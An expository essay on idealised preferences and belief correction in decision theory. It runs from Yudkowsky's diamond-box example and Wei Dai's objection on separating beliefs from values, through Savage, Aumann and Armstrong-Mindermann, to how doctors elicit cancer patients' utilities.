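# Idealised preference and extrapolated volition: applying people's values to better-informed probabilities

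## Wanting the diamond and choosing the wrong box: the idea and its terms

An idealised preference is what a person would want if their knowledge, reasoning or character were improved in some way. The idea addresses the problem that people ask for things that turn out badly by their own standards, often because they had the facts wrong. The most modest version keeps the person's goals, replaces their estimates of the facts with better ones, and works out what they should then choose. Forms of this approach appear in decision theory, medicine, ethics, political science and machine learning. How well it works depends on where the goals and the better estimates come from, and on whether anyone can distinguish the person's goals from their beliefs using what they say and do.

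The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), illustrates the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and faces two closed boxes, exactly one of which contains it. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A bystander who knows this and hands over box A does what Fred asked but doesn't help him. Although Fred asked for box A, he wants box B in a sense that Yudkowsky calls "volition".

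Yudkowsky gives no numbers, but we can add some. Suppose the diamond is worth 10 to Fred and an empty box is worth 0. These numbers are utilities, which measure how strongly a person wants each possible outcome, and a utility function is the full set of them. Suppose also that Fred is 80% confident that the diamond is in box A. That 0.8 is his credence, the probability a person gives to a claim, whether or not it fits the evidence. An action's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility. Given Fred's credence, asking for box A has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and asking for box B has an expected utility of 2, so it makes sense for him to ask for A.

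Now let someone better informed put the probability of A at 0.1. With the same utilities, A scores 1 and B scores 9. Write P(x|a) for the probability Fred gives to outcome x if he takes action a, Q(x|a) for the better-informed probability, and U(x) for Fred's utility. Fred's own reckoning gives each action the score

Σ P(x|a) U(x)

summed over the outcomes x. Belief correction replaces it with

Σ Q(x|a) U(x)

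and picks the action that now scores highest. U is the same function in both lines.

New odds do not always change the choice. If an adviser lowers Fred's probability from 0.8 to 0.6, he should still choose box A, and doubling the value of the diamond makes no difference. In other problems, the choice depends more on the utilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a walker who finds a mushroom that is either a tasty paddy straw or a deadly death cap, with utilities of +1 for a good meal, −1 for going hungry and −100 for death. At a credence of 0.8 that the mushroom is harmless, eating it has an expected utility of −19.2, compared with −1 for going hungry. Eating becomes the better choice only above about 0.98. If an expert examines the mushroom and says 0.97, this walker should still leave it alone. A hungrier walker, who rates going hungry at −5, should eat it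 at 0.97, though both walkers rank the three outcomes in the same order. Whoever corrects a person's probabilities therefore needs to know how strongly that person prefers each outcome to the others, as well as how they rank them.

The utilities also have to be ones that don't depend on Fred's beliefs. If someone had asked Fred how much he wanted box A, he would truthfully have answered 8 on this scale, because wanting the box is wanting a 0.8 chance of a diamond. If we hold that 8 fixed while changing the probabilities, we treat his mistaken belief as part of his values. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* separates basic desires from derived ones, which rest partly on beliefs, and uses the term "intrinsic utility function" for the numbers a person attaches to outcomes that settle everything they care about. Those numbers are compatible with any credences, and belief correction should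 hold them constant. Even Fred's desire for the diamond may not be basic. If he means to sell it, the 10 he assigns to it already depends on a guess about the price of diamonds.

Utility in this sense covers whatever moves a person, from bodily cravings to moral principles, and is not a measure of welfare. A mother who knowingly accepts hardship for her children is therefore following her utilities. Yudkowsky describes what goes wrong when Fred gets box A in several ways: Fred is disappointed, he will look back and wish he had chosen B, he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have picked B had he known. These descriptions agree in the original story, but not if box A contains a good glass copy of the diamond. Fred then goes home happy and never regrets his choice, even though he has no diamond and would have picked B had he known. Correcting his beliefs still leads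 to box B, because U scores whether he gets the diamond.

Working out that B is the better box does not tell the bystander how to treat Fred. Yudkowsky's options include advising him, opening the boxes, handing him B, quietly moving the diamond into A, and letting him learn from the mistake.

### What "better-informed" can mean

Q can stand for quite different things. The mildest reading is Fred's own credence after he has seen more evidence. Suppose he shakes box A and hears nothing, and that a box with a diamond in it stays silent one time in ten, while an empty box is always silent. By the ordinary rule for updating probabilities, his credence in A falls from 0.8 to about 0.29, and he switches to B. If he had started at 0.95, he would end at about 0.66 and stay with A. Fred would find it hard to disown these probabilities because they are still his, but they also depend on the credence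 he started with.

Using an expert's credences replaces Fred's starting point with the expert's. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the two differ. The statistician Leonard Savage, in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published 1954), treats probability as an individual's confidence in a proposition, and allows that two reasonable people with the same evidence may differ in their confidence. Savage suspected that taste is not the only element of decisions about which there is no disputing. An expert who has seen the boxes packed knows something Fred does not, so deferring to that expert is easy to defend. But two experts with identical evidence may correct Fred differently, and the formula does not determine which correction to use.

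Using objective frequencies still requires somebody's credence. Suppose the shop that packs the boxes has put the diamond in B nine times out of ten, so that the figure of 0.1 for A is nobody's opinion. As Savage saw, a strictly objective view applies probability to repeatable processes, and a single proposition such as "the diamond is in this box" either has no probability or has a probability of 1 if true and 0 if false. To apply the shop's record to the pair of boxes in front of Fred, somebody has to judge that this pair is typical of the shop's output, and that judgement is a credence.

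Lastly, Q can be certainty about the outcome. In Yudkowsky's version of the story, the bystander knows where the diamond is, so box A scores 0 and box B scores 10. A preference based on this certainty is also close to what philosophers usually mean by an informed preference, which is what a person would prefer if they had the relevant facts and reasoned without error.

As the odds become better informed, the recommended choice does not always move steadily towards the one the person would make if they knew everything. A case that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* takes from the philosophers Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane shows this. Rising water threatens ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and a rescuer has enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves everyone, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one.

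Count each death as −1. At even odds, blocking either shaft scores −5 and blocking neither scores −1. Now let a geologist's report raise the probability of shaft A to 0.8. Blocking A improves to −2, and blocking neither still wins. It keeps winning until the probability of A passes 0.9. Yet no rescuer who knew where the miners were would ever choose it. Asking what the rescuer would do with full knowledge can only return "block A" or "block B", and for a rescuer at 0.8 both are bad advice. (The sums assume that each death counts equally and that nothing else does. Someone who thinks it wrong to sacrifice the one miner has other utilities and may get another answer.)

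Fred's example doesn't show this gap because it has no safe third option, but the gap is common elsewhere. In another example from the same textbook, a doctor recommends a smallpox vaccine that kills about one child in a million, and the infant who receives it dies. The recommendation was right given the doctor's odds, but nobody who knew the outcome would have made it. People are rarely certain when they have to decide, so in most practical uses Q will be somebody's credences or a frequency, and the resulting choice may be one that the fully informed person would never make.

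### Changing the odds and changing the person

Belief correction is one kind of idealisation. An idealisation is any change, from one corrected fact to a transformed character, that we imagine in a person before asking what they would want. Their extrapolated volition is what they would want after a specified idealisation, as predicted by someone else or by a machine. Under Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a powerful AI would act on those extrapolated wishes of humanity that agree with one another. CEV goes well beyond correcting facts, because it is based on what people would wish if they not only "knew more", as in the example of Fred and the boxes, but also "thought faster" and "were more the people we wished we were".

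Thinking faster is the borderline case. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, they would see and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, even with no new evidence and no change in the world. Standard decision theory has trouble describing this improvement because it assumes that people already have perfect logic. Savage points out that the theory's idealised person cannot be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that logic can decide. One can sometimes avoid this problem by treating "the sticks are the best way" as a false belief and correcting it, but a person who has not thought of the teddy bear has no credence about it to correct.

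The line is much clearer with character. Fred decides to murder Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. If Steve is harmless, correcting Fred's probabilities removes this reason. In Yudkowsky's story, though, the reason is a rationalisation, and Fred simply hates Steve. Killing Steve scores highly under U whether or not he hurts people, so no choice of Q will change Fred's decision. Yudkowsky gets a different answer only by changing U. He imagines Fred with less hatred, a change Fred himself hopes for, and finds that this later Fred is horrified by the plan.

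Yudkowsky suspects that if people could routinely modify themselves, they would think Fred's regret over Steve was much like his regret over the box. Even if he is right, the two cases require very different evidence. Anyone can find out where the diamond is by opening a box, but predicting what Fred would want if he felt less hatred requires a theory of how his desires would change.

Even so, the narrower operation is not always better. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a person in an abusive relationship who does degrading things out of a strong, manipulated desire to please their partner. This person may have no significant false beliefs. Their actions fit their desires, but the desires are at fault, so correcting their beliefs would not change what they do. Other people's desires are unfinished. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, imagines a buyer who knows every specification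 of the latest Porsche and the latest Ferrari and is still unsure whether speed matters more than safety or comfort. More facts about cars will not help, and a calculation that takes U as given cannot be done because the buyer has not yet settled U.

### Beliefs and desires as separate states

Keeping U while replacing P assumes that beliefs and desires are distinct states, so that one can change without the other. David Hume gives the classic statement of this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, where he argues that reason can direct a desire towards its object but cannot create one. If a man longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and someone convinces him that it is not, the longing stops but he still likes delicious things. Hume calls a passion unreasonable only when a false judgment accompanies it, and even then he faults the judgment. Michael Smith (1987) sharpens the distinction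 in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, in a passage that Bromwich quotes: a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not, while a desire that it be so tends to endure and to move the person to bring it about. When Fred looks into box A, he loses his belief that the diamond is there but still wants it, so he reaches for box B. The PhilPapers survey of the debate lists "besire" theorists among the opponents of this view, who think that some states are both beliefs and desires. If a person has such states, correcting the belief also changes what they want, and U does not stay fixed.

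The mathematical version comes from Frank Ramsey and Savage. In 1926 Ramsey set out to measure degrees of belief and desire, and Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that he was already using expected utility to infer people's probabilities from their behaviour. He left the details unfinished, saying that working them out would be like calculating to seven decimal places a result valid only to two (quoted in Bradley 2004, *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*). Savage supplied the rigour, deriving a person's probabilities and utilities together from their preferences among actions.

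His derivation requires Hume's separation, meaning that how much a person values a consequence must not depend on which state of the world it occurs in, or on how likely they think it is. Bradley (2014) doubts that everyday problems meet this condition. Paying for a bus ticket is trivial in an ordinary week but a real loss in a week with a medical emergency, so "paying for a ticket" has no single utility until someone describes it more fully. Even where the condition holds, a person's choices may not be enough to separate their beliefs from their values. Yudkowsky and the computer engineer Wei Dai discussed this question in 2003.

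## Yudkowsky and Wei Dai, 2003: can choices show which part is belief?

In September 2003, the year before he published his proposal for CEV, Yudkowsky gave the members of SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, a formula for volition. People decide using U(x)P(x|a), their own utilities and credences. If outcome x also has an objective frequency F(x|a) that differs from the person's P(x|a), then "to a first approximation" the person's volition comes from U(x)F(x|a). This is belief correction with frequencies as the better-informed probabilities. Yudkowsky added that your volition is the decision you would make with perfect information.

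Wei Dai objected that for any utility function U and probability function P, infinitely many other pairs, U' and P', rank all the options in the same order. A person with any of these pairs would act the same way in every possible situation. Wei Dai concluded that no objective method can split a person's preferences into values and beliefs and then correct only the beliefs. Yudkowsky (2003) quoted and answered the objection in *Constructing volition*, but admitted to not having looked into the mathematics.

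### Two people who always choose alike

Wei Dai's message does not include a proof, but one takes only a few lines. Call the things a person can't control, such as the weather, the state of the world, s. An act a produces an outcome a(s) in each state, and its expected utility is Σ P(s) U(a(s)). Now take any other credence P' that is positive wherever P is, and define a new utility function:

U'(x,s) = U(x) P(s) / P'(s)

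Someone with P' and U' gives each act the score

Σ P'(s) U'(a(s),s) = Σ P'(s) U(a(s)) P(s) / P'(s) = Σ P(s) U(a(s)).

P' cancels out, so every act keeps the same expected utility. The new utilities are state-dependent, so the same outcome can be worth more in one state than in another. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's U(x) if the description of x mentions the weather.

Suppose Anna and Ben are each deciding whether to take an umbrella. Anna gives rain a probability of 0.5, and Ben gives it 0.2. Ben's utilities are Anna's, rescaled by the formula.

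| | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna takes the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Anna leaves it | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Ben takes the umbrella | 15 | 3.75 | 6 |
| Ben leaves it | 0 | 6.25 | 5 |

Anna and Ben both take the umbrella. Ben is a plausible person. He doesn't expect rain, but he would be very glad of an umbrella if it rained, and he finds one a nuisance on a dry day. Anna thinks rain is more likely than he does but minds it less.

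If both learn that the chance of rain is 0.3, Anna should leave the umbrella at home, since taking it scores 6 and leaving it scores 7. Ben should take it, since taking it scores 7.125 and leaving it scores 4.375. Anna should take the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.4, and Ben when it is above one in seven. For any chance between those two figures, an adviser who has seen only their choices cannot know which advice to give.

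Yudkowsky first suggested that the ambiguity might be harmless, because multiplying all of someone's utilities by the same constant changes the utility function but not the person's choices, before or after the correction. The constant has to be positive; Yudkowsky wrote "non-negative", but multiplying by zero would make the person indifferent to everything. The argument holds for a single constant, but Ben's utilities are Anna's multiplied by 2.5 in the rain and by 0.625 in dry weather. These two factors offset the difference between his credences and Anna's only as long as he keeps his credences.

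The objection does not affect every kind of belief correction. Suppose Anna and Ben hear a forecast of dry weather from a forecaster who predicts dry weather before 70% of dry days and 30% of wet ones. Anna's credence in rain falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and she leaves the umbrella. Ben's falls from 0.2 to just under 0.1, and he leaves it too. They will continue to agree whatever they learn, because evidence rules out states, and in each remaining state, the product of Ben's credence and his utility still equals Anna's. They also agree once they know the weather for certain, since within a single state Ben's utilities are a positive multiple of Anna's. For the same reason, the bystander who knows where Fred's diamond is can safely hand over box B, whichever of these rescaled pairs describes Fred.

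So the objection defeats the formula with F(x|a), but not Yudkowsky's remark about perfect information. The problem arises when an adviser replaces a person's credences with an expert's or with a frequency, and the new probabilities are still short of certainty, as they were for the miners and the vaccine.

### Savage's assumption and Mr. Smith's wife

Savage's theorem appears to contradict this, because it derives a single credence function from a person's preferences between bets. If you prefer a bet that gives you a prize if it rains to one that gives you the same prize if it stays dry, Savage infers that you think rain is more likely. This inference requires the prize to be worth the same to you whether or not it rains.

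A prize is worth 1 to Anna in any weather. She is indifferent between winning it if it rains and winning it if it stays dry, so Savage's method correctly puts her credence in rain at 0.5. Ben's credence in rain is 0.2, but the prize is worth 2.5 to him if it rains and 0.625 if it stays dry. Each bet therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 for him, so he is also indifferent, and the method wrongly puts his credence at 0.5. Asking him which bet on a spinning wheel is as attractive as the bet on rain doesn't help, because he would choose a wheel with an even chance of paying out, just as Anna would.

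The game theorist Robert Aumann described a more serious case in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971 and published in 1987. A Mr. Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) retells the case with Mr. Smith as a surgeon who knows the procedure. Mrs. Smith may base her decision about the operation on his opinion, so she asks a decision theorist to find out what he believes by offering him bets. Mr. Smith may value money differently if his wife dies, and Baccelli works through four ways in which its value to him might change.

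If his wife died, Mr. Smith would be downhearted and would enjoy any sum of money half as much. He thinks she has an even chance of living, so a bet that pays 100 if she lives is worth 50 to him, and one that pays 100 if she dies is worth only 25. Savage's method has to treat that two-to-one ratio as a difference in belief, which gives him a credence of two-thirds that she will survive. Mrs. Smith would hear that her husband is more hopeful than he is. If he would be so devastated by her death that no sum of money mattered to him, he would never bet on it, and by Savage's method he would count as believing it impossible.

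In both of these variations Mr. Smith's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so the decision theorist gets no warning that the result is wrong. Other reactions would give one. Suppose that as a widower Mr. Smith would become cautious and value money by its square root. At a stake of 100, he would rather bet on some one-in-ten event that can happen only if his wife lives (worth 10 to him) than on her death (worth 5). At a stake of 9, he would rather bet on her death, because the two bets are now worth 0.9 and 1.5. His bets seem to show that he has changed his mind about the odds. They break Savage's rule that the size of the prize shouldn't affect which event a person prefers to bet on.

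One could defend Savage by describing the outcomes more fully, as Bradley suggested for the bus ticket, so that "100 and a living wife" and "100 as a widower" are different outcomes, each with one fixed utility. But the theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, so Mr. Smith would need preferences even about an impossible act that gives him a living wife in the state where the operation kills her.

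Baccelli concludes that even when someone satisfies all the axioms, their choices show very little about their beliefs. If the person is willing to pay for a prize that depends on some event, they must give that event a probability above zero, but their choices don't show which of two such events they consider more likely. Savage's theorem proves that a state-independent utility function fits the choices and that only one credence function goes with it, but not that the person has that utility function. Baccelli adds that the economist Edi Karni has often pointed out the algebra behind this, which is essentially the rescaling that turned Anna into Ben.

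Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that Savage's framework allows more than one set of probabilities when utilities are state-dependent, and then give economic reasons for choosing one. Another approach is to collect hypothetical preferences as well as actual choices. We could ask Mr. Smith to suppose that the operation has exactly an even chance of success, and to say whether he would rather receive 100 if his wife dies or 60 if she lives. If money would be worth much less to him as a widower, he picks the 60. Suppose a few more answers of this kind show that it would be worth half as much. We can then infer from his real bets that he gives her an even chance of surviving. The question has to be hypothetical because no bookmaker can set the operation's actual chance. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs hypothetical preferences of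 the right kind. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two axiom systems for state-dependent preferences and finds that one of them, which relies on an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability, still fails to guarantee a unique credence.

### What a representation leaves open

The theory that Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s does without Savage's separate states and outcomes. People in this theory have preferences among propositions, such as "it rains and I have my umbrella", and the desirability V(A) of a proposition A is the average utility of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Set the scale so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0. Then for a range of values of the constant c, the credences and desirabilities

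P'(A) = P(A)(1 + cV(A)) and V'(A) = V(A) / (1 + cV(A))

give the same preferences as P and V. Only if desirability has no upper or lower limit must c be zero, which makes the credences unique.

Suppose someone thinks that a piece of good news, worth 1, and a piece of bad news, worth −1, each have a probability of 0.25, with a neutral result otherwise. With c at 0.5, this person has the same preferences as someone who assigns the good news a probability of 0.375 and a value of 2/3, and the bad news a probability of 0.125 and a value of −2. If both people are then told about a gamble with a 60% chance of the good news and a 40% chance of the bad, the first should prefer it to the neutral result, because its expected value for them is 0.2, while the second should refuse it, because its expected value for them is −0.4.

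Wei Dai returned to the question in a later post, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, which cites a related observation by Vladimir Nesov. Preferences that fit a probability function and a utility function also fit a pair of probability functions, and one can mix those two until neither clearly represents beliefs or values. A commenter replied that the choice between such descriptions is not very interesting because it doesn't change behaviour. Wei Dai answered that it matters for CEV, which replaces people's mistaken beliefs but treats their values with much more respect. An AI carrying out CEV would therefore have to distinguish beliefs from values before it started.

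Philosophers have argued over whether these alternative descriptions are different states of mind or only different notations. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Lyle Zynda (2000) points out that preferences meeting the requirements of Savage's theorem also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if we drop the assumption that people maximise expected utility. Zynda proposes to count as real only what all the descriptions share. On this view, it can be a fact that someone thinks rain is more likely than snow, but not that they think rain is twice as likely.

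Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, reply that this discards too much. People hardly need to think before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 instead of on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would think a little longer if choosing between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien. The size of the gap between two credences helps to explain the difference. Zynda's view would also cause trouble for belief correction, because working out from someone's choices how strongly they want each outcome requires knowing how much their credences contributed to each choice, and an ordering of credences doesn't show that.

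Meacham and Weisberg conclude that theorems of this kind cannot tell us what anyone believes. One could describe a cash machine as a bank clerk with a tireless work ethic, and the description would fit everything it does without being true. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes acquires Moriarty's credences and utilities but somehow keeps his old preferences. The theorem would assign him the same numbers as before, which would now be wrong. Meacham and Weisberg regard credence and utility as notions from everyday psychology that need serious experimental work before anyone can say exactly what they are. The philosopher Edward Elliott, in a draft called *Realism and representations in decision theory*, looks for a general account of when two representations are different ways of saying the same thing. For belief correction, a simple test is enough. Two descriptions of a person differ in more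 than notation if they lead to different advice once someone corrects the probabilities, as they do for Anna and Ben.

### The spinner and the limits on what people can believe

Yudkowsky's second reply was that people cannot have just any credences. Ideal reasoners obey the laws of probability, while real people break them in ways psychologists can predict, for instance by judging "A and B" more likely than A alone. He expected that limiting the possible credences would also remove the freedom in assigning utilities.

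The reply needs a rule for predicting a person's credence from what that person has seen. The laws of probability don't settle whether Ben's credence in rain is 0.2 or 0.5, because he obeys them. His credences in rain and dry weather add up to 1, and he updates correctly when he hears a forecast. A list of common errors doesn't settle it either, since it only describes how a person's credences relate to one another.

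Yudkowsky's own example relies on a rule like that. Someone sees two spinner wheels. Wheel A is one-tenth red and wheel B is nine-tenths red. They can have a chocolate ice cream if A stops on red or a vanilla one if B does, and they choose the chocolate. Most people would guess that this person prefers chocolate, and that guess is very safe. It holds as long as the person thinks B is at least as likely as A to stop on red. The person could still prefer vanilla if they believed, for some odd reason, that B hardly ever stops on red. If their credences match the painted proportions, the choice shows that they value chocolate more than nine times as much as vanilla, counting no ice cream as zero.

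The example also works because ice cream tastes the same wherever a wheel stops. Someone who enjoyed everything far more whenever wheel A stopped on red could make the same choice while liking vanilla better, but we have good reason to think no such people exist. So Yudkowsky is right that psychology can rule out most of the alternatives when people can see the odds and the prize has nothing to do with the event. An experimenter can arrange both conditions, but neither holds in Mr. Smith's situation or in many of the decisions for which people most need better information.

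### When people also reason badly

Yudkowsky also pointed out that human beings don't really have a U(x) in the theory's sense, because their choices are not consistent enough. This is a fair criticism of economists' habit of inferring beliefs and values from behaviour, but it makes Wei Dai's problem harder. An observer already had to work out a person's credences and utilities. If people also make mistakes in getting from these to an action, the observer has to work out the mistakes as well.

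Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much harder it becomes. They start from machine-learning methods that infer a reward function, the counterpart of a utility function, from a person's behaviour. They call the person's complete pattern of behaviour a policy, and whatever turns the reward function into that policy a planner. The planner includes false beliefs, biases, forgetfulness and everything else that affects how the person acts on what they want. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if together they produce the person's policy.

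Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the given policy. More observation would not help, because they already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. They also show that, whatever a machine decides to do on the person's behalf, its loss under some reward function that the evidence can't rule out is at least half the loss from the worst possible mistake.

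Results like this often go away if one prefers simple explanations to complicated ones, and most of the paper argues that this one does not. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function. Anyone who has both can run the planner on the reward function and obtain the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. They then describe three absurd pairs that come very close to this minimum. In Fred's case, they amount to saying that

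- Fred wants nothing, and asks for box A because that is what he does;
- Fred wants to do exactly what he does, so asking for box A was no mistake;
- Fred wants to avoid everything he does, and always picks the worst available option.

Each of these needs only a description of Fred's behaviour and a line or two of code. "Fred wants the diamond and is wrong about where it is" needs more, since it has to separate his goals from his errors. For a real person, a sensible account would have to give the exact size of every bias, including how it varies between situations. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

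This last step is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture supported by informal arguments. The results also depend on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the sensible account is very short. Another part of the argument doesn't need the conjecture. If we take the most sensible account of Fred, reverse his reward function, and make his planner pursue the opposite of whatever it receives, he behaves exactly as before and the program is hardly any longer. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person from someone who has the opposite wants and always acts against them.

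This is worse than the ambiguity between Anna and Ben, who agreed about what to do once they knew the weather. If someone's goals may be the exact opposite of what they seem, knowing where the diamond is doesn't help us work out what they would want.

### Assumptions, brains and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and want to find the smallest sufficient set. Later researchers tried this approach with players of a simulated landing game, assuming that each player plans nearly rationally given a mistaken idea of the physics.

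How far one can trust the answer then depends on how widely people share the assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite an experiment in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known decision puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer who takes only one answer to be rational will conclude that everyone who gives the other has made an error that should be corrected, while an observer who accepts both as rational will conclude that they have different preferences.

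Yudkowsky's main reply in 2003 was that nobody has to infer beliefs and values from choices alone. Yudkowsky wanted to "open up people's heads", find the system that produces their choices, and ask which parts behave like U(x) and which like P(x), while expecting some overlap. This answers Wei Dai's objection as stated, because two people who behave identically can still differ inside. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a full house, which only four tens in Bob's hand could beat, and Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win, and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, and have decided from his manner that he has the tens. These opposite goals lead to the same call, but a program that estimates her chances from the cards and calls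 when they are good looks quite different from one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad.

The difference is easy to see in a program whose variables have names like "probability of winning". Brains have no such labels, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone would have to establish what each signal in Alice's head stands for. Commenters on Wei Dai's later post ran into this problem with a much simpler animal, a dog that barks, is jabbed with a hot poker, and then barks less. One commenter thought the dog now values barking less. Another thought its values hadn't changed and it had learned that barking leads to pain. A third suggestion was that the jab weakens the connections that trigger barking, in which case there may be no fact about whether a belief or a value has changed. Another commenter brought up the philosopher Paul Churchland, who suspects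 that neuroscience will eventually discard the concepts of belief and desire, as chemistry discarded phlogiston.

A less drastic possibility is that human brains keep beliefs and desires fairly separate. Another comment on Wei Dai's post suggests why evolution might have favoured this. If people start from similar credences and differ mainly in what they want, they can share their conclusions without going through all the evidence. This is speculation, but if it were true, an observer would have some reason to attribute differences between people to their utilities.

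One can also learn a lot about people's beliefs without examining their brains. Meacham and Weisberg, following the philosopher David Christensen, note that beliefs affect many things besides choices, such as fear, anger and memory. If it rains, Ben should be more surprised than Anna. One could also ask them both beforehand how likely they think rain is. Economists have tended to prefer bets, partly to make sure they find the beliefs people are ready to act on. Answers can also be dishonest, and Mr. Smith might well lie to his wife to spare her feelings. But when the aim is to learn someone's utilities, the questioner can state the odds and ask what the person would choose, as doctors have done with their patients.

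## Cancer patients' values and doctors' probabilities

Doctors who use decision analysis openly practise belief correction. They ask the patient how much each outcome matters, take the probabilities from clinical data rather than the patient's own estimates, and recommend the treatment with the highest expected utility.

Clara, an invented cancer patient, must choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery has a 10% chance of killing her now and otherwise gives her 10 years. Radiation gives her 8.5 years for certain. Surgery offers more years on average, 9 against 8.5, so she should choose it if she values every year equally. But suppose her children are still at school, so the next few years matter more to her than later ones. If we represent this by making the utility of a number of years its square root, surgery scores 0.9 × √10, or 2.85, and radiation scores √8.5, or 2.92, so she should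 choose radiation.

If Clara had arrived believing that the operation kills only 3% of patients, she would have asked for surgery, which scores 3.07 on those odds. With the hospital's figure of 10%, the same values would lead her to decide against surgery. At a hospital where the operation kills only 5% of patients, surgery scores 3.00, and she would have been right to ask for it.

### Questions that state the odds

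Patients don't state their utility as a formula, such as the square root of their remaining years, so the doctor has to work it out by asking questions. One method is to find certainty equivalents. The doctor asks Clara to imagine a gamble with an even chance of 10 more years or immediate death. He then offers her a fixed number of years instead, and raises or lowers it until she has no preference between the two. If immediate death counts as 0 and 10 years as 1, the gamble is worth 0.5. Clara is indifferent at 2.5 years, so 2.5 years is also worth 0.5.

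The doctor then repeats the question with new gambles. She values an even chance of death or 2.5 years the same as about seven and a half months for certain, so seven and a half months has a utility of 0.25. She values an even chance of 2.5 or 10 years the same as a little over five and a half years, which therefore has a utility of 0.75. A smooth curve through these points gives 8.5 years a utility of about 0.92. Surgery, with its 90% chance of 10 years, has an expected utility of 0.90.

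The standard gamble holds the certain option fixed and varies the odds of the risky one. Doctors use it mostly to value states of health, such as living without a voice. The patient chooses between staying in that state and taking a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills. The doctor changes p until the patient is indifferent between the two. *Utility Assessment in Cancer Patients* (1994) defines the utility of the state as that value of p. If full health is valued at 1 and death at 0, a patient who is indifferent at p = 0.8 values life without a voice at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

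*A clinical decision support system learned from data to personalize treatment recommendations* describes a version for breast cancer, using software that estimates a patient's chance of staying free of metastasis for five years. The doctor first explains the lasting harms of chemotherapy. The patient, Mary, then supposes that chemotherapy would guarantee five years without metastasis, and says how high her chance of the same result without it would have to be for her to refuse the drugs. Say she answers 0.95, and the software estimates her chances at 93% with chemotherapy and 90% without. If metastasis counts as 0 either way, chemotherapy scores 0.95 × 0.93, or about 0.88, and going without scores 0.90, so she should refuse it. If her chance without the drugs were 80%, she should accept.

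Clara's answers are easier to interpret than Mr. Smith's bets on his wife's operation. The doctor's questions fix the odds at 50-50, so her answers should depend only on how much she values the years.

That requires Clara to take the odds at face value. If she thinks of herself as lucky and hears 50% as 60%, she will hold out for 3.6 certain years instead of 2.5, and the doctor will conclude that she minds an early death less than she does. People who believe the stated odds may still not weigh them evenly. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, describe a game that three-quarters of players leave at the first stage with nothing. Asked in advance what they would want if they got through, 74% of respondents preferred a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $45. Other respondents chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, which are the same odds overall, and only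 42% took the $30. Certainty seems to have an attraction of its own. One option in a standard gamble is always certain, so the doctor may record that attraction as a high utility for living with the illness. (Some theorists treat attitude to risk as a third quantity, separate from belief and utility.)

### Lungs and voices

In *Fallacy of the Five-Year Survival in Lung Cancer* (1978), the radiologist Barbara McNeil and her colleagues Weichselbaum and Pauker put such questions to real patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery offered better five-year survival than radiotherapy and possibly a longer life on average, but it carried an immediate risk of death. The interviewers used 50-50 lotteries like Clara's, with immediate death as the bad outcome, and the patients were very reluctant to risk it. When the researchers combined these attitudes with survival data for the two treatments, radiotherapy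 was the better choice for several of the patients.

Their next study examined what people would give up to keep their voices. For a cancer that had immobilised the vocal cords but not spread beyond the larynx, about 60% of patients lived three years if the larynx was removed, but they lost normal speech. Radiation preserved speech, but only 30 to 40% lived three years. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 firefighters and 25 managers and executives. This time the lotteries offered an even chance of a full life expectancy or death within a few months. The researchers calculated that about 20% of the volunteers, or about seven people, would choose radiation.

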